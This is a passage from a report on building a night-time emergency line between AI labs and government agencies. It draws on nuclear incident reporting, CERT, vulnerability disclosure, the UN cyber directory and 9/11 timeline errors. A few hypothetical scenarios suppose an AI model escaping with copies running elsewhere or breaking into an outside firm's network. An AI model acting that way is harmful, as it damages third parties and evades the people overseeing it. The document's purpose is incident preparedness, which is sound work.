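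Six people is a large staff for a line that seldom gets calls. The NRC receives about 563 responses a year across its three kinds of event worksheet, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026), a machine-written digest of the agency's notice. That is about one and a half a day from the whole regulated industry, including fuel plants and research reactors. A handful of AI labs would probably call less often, so two calls a day is a cautious planning figure.

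### The chance of an engaged line

Suppose a desk with one officer gets an average of two calls a day, and each lasts an hour. After each call, the line is free for an average of 12 hours, so it is busy for one hour in every 13, or 7.7% of the time. Because calls arrive at random, that is also the chance that a caller finds it busy. Over a year, about 56 of the 730 calls would not get through.

The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out the general case for telephone exchanges in 1917. His formula, known as Erlang B, needs the number of seats, N, and the load, a, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by their average length in hours. The chance that all the seats are busy is

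B = (a^N / N!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^N/N!)

Two one-hour calls a day make a load of 2/24, or 0.083. With one seat, the chance that a caller finds the line engaged is 0.083 ÷ 1.083 = 7.7%, as before. With two seats, the numerator becomes 0.083² ÷ 2 = 0.0035 and the denominator becomes 1.087, so the chance falls to about 0.3%, or two or three calls a year.

The formula assumes that calls are independent and that blocked callers give up. Neither assumption holds in a crisis. If several labs discover the same stolen credentials on the same evening, or one attack hits all of them, they will call at the same time and keep redialling. The second results column below shows a bad night with one new call an hour, each still lasting an hour.

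| Seats | Staff needed | Engaged on an ordinary day | Engaged on a bad night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 7.7% | 50% |
| 2 | 10.5 | 0.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 15.75 | 0.01% | 6% |

If an agency uses a power like the NRC's to keep a lab on the phone for ten hours, a desk with one seat can take no other calls during that time. The NRC avoids this by calling in a reactor specialist for one network and a radiation specialist for the other, who take over from the duty officer. A desk that expects to hold lines open therefore seems to need at least two seats and a list of people who can come in within the hour. A third permanent seat would cost five more salaries and help on perhaps a few nights a year.

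### A staffed desk or an on-call rota

A pager is cheaper than a permanent desk. Six officials with other jobs each carry it one week in six, and the agency pays them an allowance. This arrangement is reasonable for a regional office that expects one serious call in several years, and the NRC's region used it in 1979.

The NRC's backup failed because both contacts were commuting at 7:10 on a working morning. A rota's designer could easily miss this kind of shared cause. If each of two people fails to respond to one page in ten, the chance that both fail is one in a hundred only if their reasons are unrelated. Two officials asleep in the same time zone, or at the same conference, could also miss a page for the same reason.

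The NRC staffs its desk around the clock and keeps specialists on call. Whoever answers the phone pages the specialists, and has several names for each post in case someone misses the page. The equivalent for AI would be a permanent desk at an agency that already works nights, with model experts from CAISI on call. The desk could promise to answer within seconds, but the experts might take half an hour, and the lab should know that in advance.

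### What the duty officer must know and be allowed to do

At 8:31 on the morning of the accident, one NRC headquarters official told another not to bother coming in, because the reactor seemed to be all right. At 8:57 Edson Case, a senior reactor official, told a commissioner that part of the core had probably been uncovered. Case was right, and water did not fully cover the core again until about 10:30. He and the first official had drawn different conclusions from the same limited information: a fast cooldown, signs of failed fuel, and a bubble in the reactor vessel.

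A duty officer needs less expertise than Case, but enough to recognise which facts are alarming and wake someone like Case. On an AI desk, that means understanding what model weights are, what an agent can do with a stolen password, why copies of a model running elsewhere are worse than one runaway process, and what a lab can and cannot learn from its logs. Someone who only reads a script and forwards the notes will rank calls by how worried the caller sounds. The NRC gives the job to its own technical staff.

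Who has authority is harder to settle. Bernero's group thought the most significant gap in the NRC's emergency plans was that nobody had defined the agency's role in a serious accident. That afternoon the officials were still working out that role. They told Commissioner Victor Gilinsky that the utility was absolutely in charge, and he warned them not to let it start asking the NRC what to do.

The modern duty officer takes the call, classifies it, calls in the agency's staff and alerts other federal agencies, all without needing a superior's permission. The company still runs the reactor. A duty officer for AI incidents could work on similar terms, with written authority to wake named officials, bring another agency into the call, keep a line open and warn a company under attack. Decisions to seize a server or order a lab to shut down a model would go to somebody more senior, and the officer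 would need to know who that is on any given night.

### Nights and handovers

The accident began at four in the morning, when people generally perform worst. There is fairly good evidence that night work raises the risk of mistakes, though none of it comes from emergency phone desks. *Shift Work, Safety and Productivity* (Folkard and Tucker, 2003) pooled studies of industrial accidents and injuries. Risk was about 18% higher on afternoon shifts and 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. It also rose over successive nights, and was about 36% higher on the fourth night than on the first. The comparisons are observational, and a factory can differ at night in other ways, such as having fewer supervisors.

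The evidence against long shifts is stronger. Landrigan and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, randomly assigned junior doctors to a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, or to a shorter one. Serious errors were 36% more frequent on the traditional schedule (136 compared with 100 per 1,000 patient-days). This counts against a rota on which an official works all day, answers the pager at 3 a.m. and then manages the incident until the following evening.

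Shorter shifts mean more handovers, where information gets lost. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) describes a programme that trained doctors at nine hospitals to hand over patients in a fixed order, ending with the incoming doctor repeating the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23% across 10,740 admissions, and preventable harm by 30%. The study compared results before and after the training without a control group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, so the true effect may be smaller. But the method is simple, and a duty officer could hand over every open incident the same way: how bad it is, what has happened, what the desk has promised and by when, and what might go wrong next.

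Shift handovers can help too. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island had been draining coolant from the reactor for over two hours when someone closed the backup valve behind it. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested this, but also said that the crew had run out of other ideas.

With 5.25 people per seat, each person works about 1.3 of the week's seven night shifts, so nobody needs to work four in a row. If a six-person desk loses a third of its staff, as CISA has across the agency, the remaining four must each work 42 hours a week to keep the seat filled, even with no leave, training or overlap at handover.

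On paper, CISA could still staff this, since two seats would take 11 of the roughly 300 people its acting director planned to hire. But an officer who can follow a call about an escaped model can also work for the companies that make the models, for much higher pay and without night shifts.

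## 1988 onward: Computer emergency teams, contact directories and vulnerability disclosure

The NRC could install a direct telephone in every control room because it licensed every reactor, but the Internet of 1988 had no regulator. It connected more than 500 networks and over 60,000 computers, mostly for researchers. Each site looked after its own security, and some did not know who their system managers were.

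On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. The first reports came at nine o'clock, and by early the next morning the worm was running on thousands of machines, according to GAO (1989), a review by Congress's audit office. It destroyed no files, but its copies clogged the machines they ran on. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is a guess scaled up from one university. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number between 1,000 and 3,000.

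### Fighting a worm without phone numbers

By late Thursday, programmers at Berkeley had published fixes for the two software flaws the worm used. Getting the fixes to other sites was harder. People who spotted the worm did not know whom to tell, and many disconnected their sites from the Internet, which kept out both the worm and the instructions for removing it. TechZone360's *Morris Worm Outbreak Marks 25th Anniversary* (2013) recalls that most of the experts kept in touch by email and had no list of each other's phone numbers. Clausing (2013), who was running computers at the time, remembered taking them offline and relying on the telephone for news.

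At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard, who had heard from Morris, sent a mailing list good instructions for blocking the worm but left them unsigned. The mail system was so disrupted that the message took more than a day to arrive. Prompt delivery might not have helped much, since readers would have had to change their mail software on a stranger's advice. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, received conflicting advice about repairs and had no specialist on site who could tell which to trust.

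On 8 November, more than 75 researchers and officials met at the NSA's computer security centre and called for a single place to report problems and get solutions. Within days, DARPA, the Pentagon agency that had paid for the Internet's early development, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Make Tech Easier reports that CERT had a phone number twelve days after the worm. Two government bodies also prepared message systems that would work if Internet email failed.

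CERT began with a staff of five and more than 100 outside specialists who agreed to take calls in their own fields. Early guidance advised such teams to answer a telephone at all hours and read a mailbox during business hours. Five people cannot quite staff one seat around the clock once they take leave. CERT's advisories in the 1990s told readers that staff responded from 8:30 to 5:00 Eastern time and were on call for emergencies at other times. This arrangement was closer to the NRC's 1979 pager rota than to the NRC's later operations centre.

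CERT also had no authority. It could recommend that a site install a repair but couldn't require it, and GAO wanted a federal group above CERT to set policy. The lack of authority probably had an advantage, because an administrator who had been careless with passwords could call CERT without confessing to a regulator, much as British victims can now call the NCSC.

### How a team shows that it is real

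Other organisations quickly copied CERT. The US Department of Energy began setting up its own team in February 1989. That October, another worm, on NASA's network, showed that the new teams coordinated poorly. In 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. To join, a team needs two existing members as sponsors, and one of them must first visit its premises. A member who gets a call from an unfamiliar member team in another country therefore knows at least that a sponsor has visited that team's office.

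Callers also need to know what a team will do for them. *Expectations for Computer Security Incident Response* (RFC 2350; Brownlee and Guttman, 1998) provides a standard form for teams to fill in and publish. It has spaces for the team's phone number and time zone, the date of the last update, the people the team serves, who pays for it, how it handles confidential information, and what authority it has. The entry on authority would have been useful at Three Mile Island. A lab and an agency could each write such a page in a day, and the lab's should say whether its duty officer can stop a test.

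The form also has a space for the team's public encryption key. Anyone can use the key to send the team a message that only it can read, or to check that a message came from the team, but not to verify the identity of a telephone caller. An impostor can publish a key too, so since 2000 European teams have used Trusted Introducer, a service that lists a new team only with the support of teams already known to the service. Teams that want the higher "accredited" status must supply fuller details and keep them current.

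Teams that trust each other still have to agree on how widely a message may be shared, and for this they use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains. RED information is only for the people who receive it directly. AMBER information may be shared with people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it, and AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. GREEN information may be shared within the wider security community, and CLEAR information may be shared with anyone. The labels have no legal force, and no technical control enforces them.

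They can also delay warnings to victims. Suppose the lab whose model has broken into an outside firm calls an agency at 3 a.m. and marks everything RED, out of habit or on a lawyer's advice. Under the protocol, the duty officer then needs the lab's permission to warn the firm. The lab should agree beforehand that an agency may always give victims the information they need to protect themselves.

Contact details also go out of date. RFC 9116, an Internet standard published in 2022, describes a small text file called security.txt that an organisation puts on its website to say where to report security problems. The file must contain an expiry date, which the standard recommends setting less than a year ahead. A list of lab and agency night numbers could easily include expiry dates too, so that callers could see before dialling whether a number was overdue for confirmation.

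### Night contacts between states

Police forces needed something similar because evidence of computer crime is often in another country and disappears quickly. The G8 governments began a network of round-the-clock contacts in 1997. Article 35 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, requires each member state to name a contact that is available 24 hours a day, seven days a week, with trained and equipped staff. The contact must give technical advice, have data preserved, and help collect evidence and find suspects, or quickly get the responsible office to do so.

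The arrangement usefully separates urgent preservation from ordinary legal procedure. A contact can ask its counterpart to have a company's records preserved the same night. Under Article 29, the records must then stay intact for at least 60 days while the asking state sends a formal request to see them, so nobody has to decide overnight whether to hand them over. An agency could also ask a lab to preserve its records at the end of a first call, because ordinary systems often delete logs on a schedule.

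It is less clear how well these networks respond. UNIDIR (2023), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that contact details in directories may be out of date and found that only a few secretariats send test messages and time the replies.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, runs a directory that lets governments reach each other about cyber incidents. An expert group first mentioned national contacts in 2013, states agreed to the directory in 2022, and it opened on 9 May 2024 with 92 states, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026). States name diplomatic and technical contacts, who get access to an online portal. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, describes the directory as a direct link for states that do not already have one.

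UNODA tests the directory every six months by emailing every contact and asking for a reply within 48 hours (Dominioni says 24 hours). A UNODA official reported the results of the 10 December 2024 test to a meeting of states, and Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) has the transcript.

| Result of the December 2024 test | Contacts | Share of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Replied within 48 hours | 179 | 63.7% |
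| Replied late | 22 | 7.8% |
| Did not reply | 67 | 23.8% |
| Missing from the published figures | 13 | 4.6% |

Of the 112 states in the directory, 46 had replies from all their contacts, 46 from some and 20 from none. A government that picked one contact at random had roughly a two-in-three chance of an answer within two days. Writing to every listed contact would have got some answer from 82% of states, though some of those answers may have been late.

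These are poor figures for a seven-month-old directory, but a missing reply doesn't prove that an entry was out of date. The test fell shortly before Christmas, and UNODA's official admitted that its sending address was complicated and asked delegates to save it so that messages would not go to junk mail. Whatever the reason for the silence, someone looking for help would not get it. UNODA sent a diplomatic note to the mission of each state whose contact had not replied, and planned to stop announcing the dates of its tests.

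The operators of the line between Washington and Moscow tested it every hour. An email that allows two days for a reply is a much weaker test, because it shows only whether somebody still reads the mailbox. A lab and an agency should test their channel with an unannounced phone call at night and measure the response time in minutes.

At a UN session in July 2026, covered by the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Argentina's delegate said that connectivity tests would not make the UN directory succeed unless states trusted it enough to use it. Vanuatu's delegate said that the directory, the contacts under a new UN cybercrime treaty, the links between response teams and the regional arrangements all lead to the same few officials, and that confidence in these channels comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used".

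States held an exercise in March 2025 in which contacts exchanged messages about a fictional incident over three hours. They have not agreed on a standard message form, even a voluntary one. Dominioni reports that proposals for mandatory forms met objections about sovereignty.

The directory is also closed to companies. Dominioni records that the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI labs, were among those cautious about proposals to include private-sector contacts. The directory's 281 contacts averaged about two and a half per state, whereas FIRST, which admits company teams, has 31 member teams in Mexico alone, according to its delegate at a United Nations session in July 2026. If a Chinese lab's model attacked an American hospital, the directory could connect the two governments, but each would still need its own way to reach the lab or the hospital.

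Personal ties seem to have mattered more than directories in the one success that a delegate described in detail. Tonga's delegate said existing relationships brought help quickly when attackers hit the country's health system in 2025. Tonga later named the culprits jointly with Australia and New Zealand.

### Reporting a flaw before publishing it

Response teams also had to decide how to handle flaws that nobody had yet used in an attack. In October 1988 Berkeley sent out a repair for a flaw in a program that moved files between Internet sites. Anyone who read the repair could work out the flaw. In November and December intruders used the flaw to break into several sites, including Mitre, a defence research company, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Mitre had repaired many of its computers but not the one the intruders found. Livermore was still waiting for a repair from another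 software supplier.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure grew out of such cases. A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software (the "finder") reports it privately to the company (the "vendor"), with enough detail to reproduce it. The vendor confirms receipt of the report, checks the flaw, and starts on a repair. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects dozens of vendors, the finder can bring in a coordinator such as CERT, which has contacts at many companies and can pass the details to them.

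Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret while the vendor prepares a repair. This period is called the embargo, and it is usually an informal agreement rather than a contract. It ends on an agreed date, when the vendor releases the repair and the finder publishes an account of the flaw.

A vendor could delay that date forever, so finders set a limit. Since 2000, CERT has published flaws after 45 days, whether or not a repair exists, unless there are special reasons to publish earlier or later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. In the example, CERT's limit would fall on 15 April and Project Zero's on 30 May.

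Vendors already had reasons in 1989 to want more time for repairs. Officials at one large company told GAO that a single repair required about 12 different patches, that each patch could introduce new holes, and that distributing one could cost millions of dollars. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. That average was still a week over CERT's 45-day limit, even though these vendors were used to dealing with Google.

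Embargoes are hardest to keep when many companies have to prepare together. On 1 June 2017 Google's researchers told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre, one of two related weaknesses in the design of their processors. The news leaked, and the companies went public on 3 January 2018, about a week earlier than planned. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government's response team beforehand, because it had no sign that anyone was using the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers in advance, including Chinese technology companies.

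By contrast, China has since September 2021 required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days. That November an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a very widely used logging program, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program, as disclosure custom recommends. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

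Disclosure practice doesn't settle when a lab should tell a government about a flaw its model has found. Telling officials early lets them protect power grids and hospitals, but intelligence agencies could also exploit the flaw before the vendor fixes it. The least controversial rule for an escalation channel would be to call when an attack is under way or imminent, and to leave other flaws to the vendor and the coordinator.

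### Who knew about Heartbleed, and when

When the embargo ends, the finder usually publishes the flaw with a timeline that gives the dates of the report, the vendor's reply, any extension and the repair. These timelines are the closest thing security researchers have to a public record of who knew what and when. Their limits are clear in the case of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. Grubb (2014), a journalist at The Sydney Morning Herald, pieced the dates together in *Heartbleed disclosure timeline*.

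| Date in 2014 | Event | What supports the date |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March or earlier | Google finds the flaw | The time on Google's patch file gives only the latest likely date |
| 1 April | Google tells the OpenSSL team | Both sides confirm it |
| 2 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish firm, finds the same flaw | The firm's word |
| 3 April | Codenomicon tells Finland's national cyber centre | A government body at the other end |
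| 7 April | OpenSSL publishes the flaw and the repair | Anyone could see it |

As with the NRC's published notices, the dates on which one organisation told another are more reliable than the dates of discovery, which rest on each finder's own statement. Google had a patch on 21 March and was repairing its own servers before the OpenSSL team heard of the problem 11 days later. Outsiders cannot know how long before 21 March Google's researcher had found it.

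The gaps in the Heartbleed timeline matter as much as its entries. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had fixed its systems by 31 March, a day before the OpenSSL team knew about the bug, and its chief executive would not tell Grubb how the company found out. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years. The agency denied this, and a disclosure timeline could not settle the question.

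Ordinary disclosure timelines also tend to give days rather than hours, which is precise enough to check a 90-day limit but not a lab's claim that it called within ten minutes. The finder usually writes the timeline afterward, and vendors seldom publish their own version.

In July 2025 Project Zero started a trial that fixes part of this. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the limit expires, but does not describe the flaw. The vendor can then object while memories are fresh, and nobody can quietly change the start date afterwards. The date of discovery still depends on the finder's word.

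### Whether warnings get flaws fixed

Researchers have tested what happens when someone warns thousands of strangers about a security problem. They scan the Internet for vulnerable systems, warn some of the owners, keep the rest as a control group, and scan again.

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) reports an early test of whether notifying network operators of a vulnerability leads to repairs. The researchers emailed half of the affected operators they could find and delayed emailing the rest. Over the following days, 39.5% of the first group made repairs, compared with 26.8% of those not yet contacted. Heavy news coverage of Heartbleed at the time probably helped.

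*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested notices about more routine problems, such as industrial control equipment that anyone on the Internet could reach. The notices went to the contact in the public register of Internet addresses, to national response teams, or to the US government's team. Some were a few lines long, with or without a link, and others gave a full explanation. Full explanations sent directly to the registered contact worked best, with about 11% more contacts acting than in the control group. Most contacts still did nothing, many of those who acted repaired only some of their systems, and reminders made no difference.

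That counts against relays. A response team has to read the message, find the owner and write again, and each step loses some recipients. The problem is smaller for an agency that already has the victim's after-hours phone number.

*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016), which covered more than 44,000 vulnerable websites, helps explain why so few people act on vulnerability reports. The researchers tried general addresses such as "webmaster", the contacts in domain registration records, hosting companies, and go-betweens such as response teams. Recipients opened only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports sent, or 5.8%. When owners read a report, they fixed the problem about 40% of the time. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable.

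Multiplying the two rates shows that repairs followed about 2.3% of the reports, and some of those owners would have updated their software anyway. If every owner had read the message and acted like those who did, the figure would have been 40%. That is too optimistic, because people who open a stranger's security warning are probably more careful than people who delete it. Even so, the larger loss came from owners not reading the message.

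Stock and colleagues tried again in *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), with more than 24,000 domains, and also used the telephone, social media and post. They found that spam filters blocked messages, some recipients didn't trust the sender, and others knew about the flaw but did not fix it. None of the other media looked more promising than email for a large campaign.

The telephone result is weak evidence against a hotline between labs and governments, because the callers were academics phoning people who had never heard of them, and an unexpected caller who says your website has a security problem sounds like a fraudster. A lab that has exchanged names, numbers and keys with an agency beforehand has dealt with two of the three obstacles. The third is a recipient who knows about the problem and does nothing, and overcoming it requires an officer with authority to act.

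### More true reports than anyone can handle

The experiments assume that a warned owner has time to make the repair. In 2025 many maintainers of free software were already short of time because AI chatbots made it easy to write plausible reports of nonexistent flaws. Stenberg (2025), lead developer of the file transfer program curl, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that only about 5% of the year's security submissions to the project were genuine.

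The newer problem is the number of valid reports. By mid-November 2026, software makers and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, but because that share has stayed constant while the number of flaws has doubled, there are twice as many attacks to deal with.

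Microsoft can hire people, but many of the maintainers who receive such reports are volunteers. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which puts the fixed share at 4.3%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Some reports may also have been only weeks old, leaving little time for a fix.

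Even a small excess of reports over fixes eventually makes maintainers miss the 45- and 90-day disclosure deadlines. If maintainers can fix ten flaws a week, in order of arrival, and 12 reports arrive each week, the backlog grows by two a week. After 32 weeks, 64 reports are waiting, and a new one takes about 45 days to be fixed. After 64 weeks, it takes about 90 days. If 20 reports arrive each week, the waits reach 45 and 90 days after about six and 13 weeks. From then on, each deadline expires before the flaw is fixed, and publishing on time tells attackers about flaws they can still exploit.

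Sorting reports by severity keeps the worst flaws from waiting behind trivial ones, but sorting also takes time. At half an hour each, a first look at those 4,866 reports would take one person 2,433 hours, or 76 weeks at 32 working hours a week after leave and training. The US government's response in the second half of 2026 included a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI.

A lab could also send only as many reports as the maintainers can handle, starting with the most serious flaws. It would then hold a backlog of unreported flaws, which another company's model might also find or an intruder in the lab's systems might steal. Sending everything at once at least lets people who know the software choose what to fix first.

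An agency that wants urgent calls from labs should keep flaw reports off the same line. CISA's night desk and a lab's security team both receive routine reports and emergencies, and an officer with several hundred unread items cannot quickly tell which one concerns a model already inside somebody's network. The agency needs a separate number with a narrow rule for using it, and staff who send everything else to the ordinary queue.

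## 2001 onward: September 11 and records from which a timeline can be checked

On 11 September 2001 hijackers took over four American airliners in little more than an hour. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which directs civil air traffic, was tracking the airliners, but the fighter jets that might have stopped them were commanded by NORAD, the air defence command. NORAD's control room for the region was the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS) in Rome, New York. Whether a fighter could have reached any of the airliners depended largely on when the FAA told NEADS about them.

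NORAD published a list of those times a week later. In May 2003 its witnesses gave the 9/11 Commission a fuller account, which implied that NEADS had 14 minutes' warning about one airliner and 47 minutes' about another. The Commission's staff checked the control-room tapes and found that NEADS had received neither warning.

### What the tapes showed

The table compares the official account of those two flights with the times that the 9/11 Commission's staff established. The staff's findings appear in *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a staff statement from June 2004, and in chapter 1 of the Commission's final report.

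| | American 77 | United 93 |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD's press release, September 2001 | FAA told NEADS at 9:24 | "N/A" |
| NORAD's testimony, May 2003 | 9:24 | 9:16 |
| Warning this implied | 14 minutes | 47 minutes |
| First notice on the tapes | 9:34, that the flight was lost | 10:07, that it was a hijacking |
| Crash | 9:37:46 | 10:03:11 |

The 9:16 time for United 93 was impossible, because the hijackers did not attack until about 9:28. The 9:24 time for American 77 was harder to disprove, because NEADS did get a call from the FAA at about that time and logged a hijacking.

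The call concerned a different aircraft. At 9:21 the FAA's Boston centre told NEADS that American 11, the first hijacked airliner, was still in the air and heading for Washington, though it had hit the World Trade Center about 35 minutes earlier. The 9/11 Commission never found the source of the mistake. NEADS launched fighters from Langley air base in Virginia to intercept the nonexistent flight, and the log entry for 9:24 reads "American Airlines #N334AA hijacked". According to the endnotes to the Commission's report, N334AA was American 11's tail number. Tapes from FAA centres and logs from three levels of NORAD also tied the launch to American 11.

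NEADS learned about American 77 by chance at 9:34, when it called the FAA's Washington centre to ask about American 11 and a manager mentioned that the centre had lost American 77 too. Two minutes later, Boston reported an unidentified aircraft six miles from the White House. The military had a minute or two to react, and its fighters were about 150 miles away.

The delay over United 93 occurred inside the FAA, whose headquarters knew of the hijacking by 9:34. At 9:36 the Cleveland centre, which was tracking the plane, asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to ring a nearby base. Managers replied that people well above them had to decide. When they raised the matter with headquarters at 9:49, they were told that "everybody just left the room". Cleveland rang NEADS at 10:07, 33 minutes after headquarters had learned of the hijacking and four minutes after the crash. The 9/11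 Commission concluded that NEADS had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking and no advance notice of the other three.

### How two agencies agreed on a wrong time

The FAA's chronology also gave 9:24 for American 77, so the two agencies seemed to confirm each other. Zinser (2006), in *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral*, found that an FAA executive had taken the time from the NEADS log without checking the tail number. The FAA then copied it from its chronology onto its website and into an answer to the Commission. The FAA's agreement was not independent evidence, because every version came from the same misread line.

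*9-11: NEADS tapes and logs*, by Miles Kara, a former member of the Commission's staff, describes another copying error. On the night of 16 September 2001 a NORAD general asked NEADS for the details of the call about American 77, because the FAA was to brief the White House the next day. A colonel at NEADS searched the log and sent back 13:42 universal time (9:42 in Washington), but the log entry was for 13:34. The colonel also spent six hours with a colleague trying to get information out of four tapes with 24 recording channels.

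NORAD's draft press release gave 9:16 for United 93. Its public affairs director told the Commission's staff that he removed the time because he had lost confidence in it, but he could not remember why. The time reappeared in the 2003 testimony. A note beside the deletion recording who made it and why would probably have kept the time out of the testimony.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Forensic Capabilities and Incident Reporting Related to Air Defense Actions* (2005) describes how NORAD compiled the first account from handwritten logs, radar data, unfinished transcripts and personal recollection. Some of the handwriting was illegible, and nobody kept a file showing where each time came from. Officers did this work on top of running a new round-the-clock air patrol. NEADS had a historian but moved that person to the radar screens. A lab in an emergency will also be tempted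 to move its note-taker to work on the problem.

Inspectors general at both departments found no evidence that officials had lied. A 2006 Pentagon review, quoted in beSpacific's *DOD IG Review of Inaccurate 9/11 Related Testimony by FAA and DOD*, attributed the errors to a lack of capability and thoroughness. But the errors made the Langley launch look like a sensible response to a real hijacking and the FAA look faster than it had been. Without the tapes, outsiders would have had no good way to tell whether a mistake was honest or self-serving.

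### What each side should record

Both ends should record the calls. FAA centres and NEADS each taped their own lines, so neither could change its account of a conversation without contradicting the other's recording. But before September 11 the FAA recorded none of the telephones at its Washington operations centre, although the nuclear regulator had been taping its own for over twenty years. At NEADS, two channels failed to record, according to Kara's *9-11: The NEADS audio files*. The controllers of the fighters over New York used those channels, so no tape shows how the fighters came to patrol the city.

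By 2006 the FAA recorded most of its operations centre's lines, but Zinser noted that it still did not record the priority lines of its most senior officials. People are most likely to use those lines to make the decisions that an inquiry will later examine. There is no documentary evidence of the call in which President Bush and Vice President Cheney say they first agreed to let fighters shoot down hijacked airliners, and two people taking notes near Cheney did not mention it. The Commission could time a later call, at 10:18, from a log.

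Recordings also correct memory. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, told the Commission in 2004 that he did not believe he had discussed sending up fighters with a colleague that morning. On a tape from 9:53, a headquarters employee says the two were discussing it at that moment. The tape did not capture the discussion itself, so this evidence is secondhand, but the employee was speaking at the time and Belger nearly three years later.

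Staff should write log entries as events happen and correct them by adding a new entry. In May 2003 the FAA told the 9/11 Commission that its Air Force liaison had joined a conference call "immediately" after the first crash. In fact the liaison joined only after the Pentagon was hit, nearly an hour later. Three FAA executives discovered the mistake, but each assumed somebody else would correct it, so a log needs a named person responsible for corrections.

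A timeline needs separate entries for when an organisation learned of an incident, when it told an authority and when it received an acknowledgement. American Airlines' headquarters knew at 9:05 that hijackers had taken Flight 77, but the military never received notice that it was a hijacking. A single "time of notification" would not show that kind of delay. The same problem arose in July 2026, when accounts of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident conflicted.

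The shootdown order shows why acknowledgement should be separate from delivery. A written message with the order reached NEADS at 10:31, but the commander there did not understand its consequences and did not pass it on. At 10:39 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked Cheney whether the order had reached the fighters, and Cheney said it had. The pilots NEADS had sent to Washington still had instructions only to identify aircraft. An acknowledgement should therefore come from the person who has to act, and should repeat the instruction.

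An agency can also be missing from a conference call without anyone noticing. The Pentagon opened a call at 9:29 and asked the FAA for an update, but got no answer because no one had added the FAA to the call. Operators had trouble finding secure phone numbers. The FAA joined at 10:17, but its representative had no responsibility for hijackings. Each agency should log who joined and when.

The FAA afterwards set up the Domestic Events Network, a permanently open line monitored by NORAD, the Department of Homeland Security and air traffic centres. It removes the delay of dialling, but an error on it reaches everyone at once. In June 2004, as a plane carrying the governor of Kentucky to President Reagan's funeral approached Washington, the FAA wrongly announced on the network that the plane was sending a transponder signal. This was one of several errors that led to the evacuation of the Capitol.

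### Clocks that agree

The FAA and NEADS tapes could be compared because both carried accurate times. FAA specialists certified theirs against universal time, and NEADS took its timestamps from the US Naval Observatory's clock. The times in other records were less reliable. A sergeant transcribing the tapes found that the NEADS radar files were off by 25 seconds. When the recorder's manufacturer recovered damaged tracks in 2003, its process shifted every timestamp by 20 minutes, for reasons nobody worked out. The Commission could place events on the Pentagon conference call only to within three minutes, which is longer than the warning the military had of the plane approaching the Pentagon.

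Even an accurately timed record can be matched to the wrong event. Two seismologists put the crash of United 93 at 10:06:05, give or take five seconds, nearly three minutes after the 9/11 Commission's time. The Commission rejected their figure because the ground signal was too faint to link to the crash. It based its own time on the flight recorders, radar and air traffic tapes, which agreed to within a second. One of the seismologists later conceded that their data were not definitive.

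Most computers now set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The computer sends a request to a time server and records, by its own clock, when the request left and when the reply arrived. The server reports when it received the request and when it sent the reply. Suppose a lab's logging computer is 25 seconds behind, and messages take 30 milliseconds each way.

| Event | Clock | Reading |
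|---|---|---|
| Question leaves | Lab's | 03:10:00.000 |
| Question arrives | Server's | 03:10:25.030 |
| Answer leaves | Server's | 03:10:25.031 |
| Answer arrives | Lab's | 03:10:00.061 |

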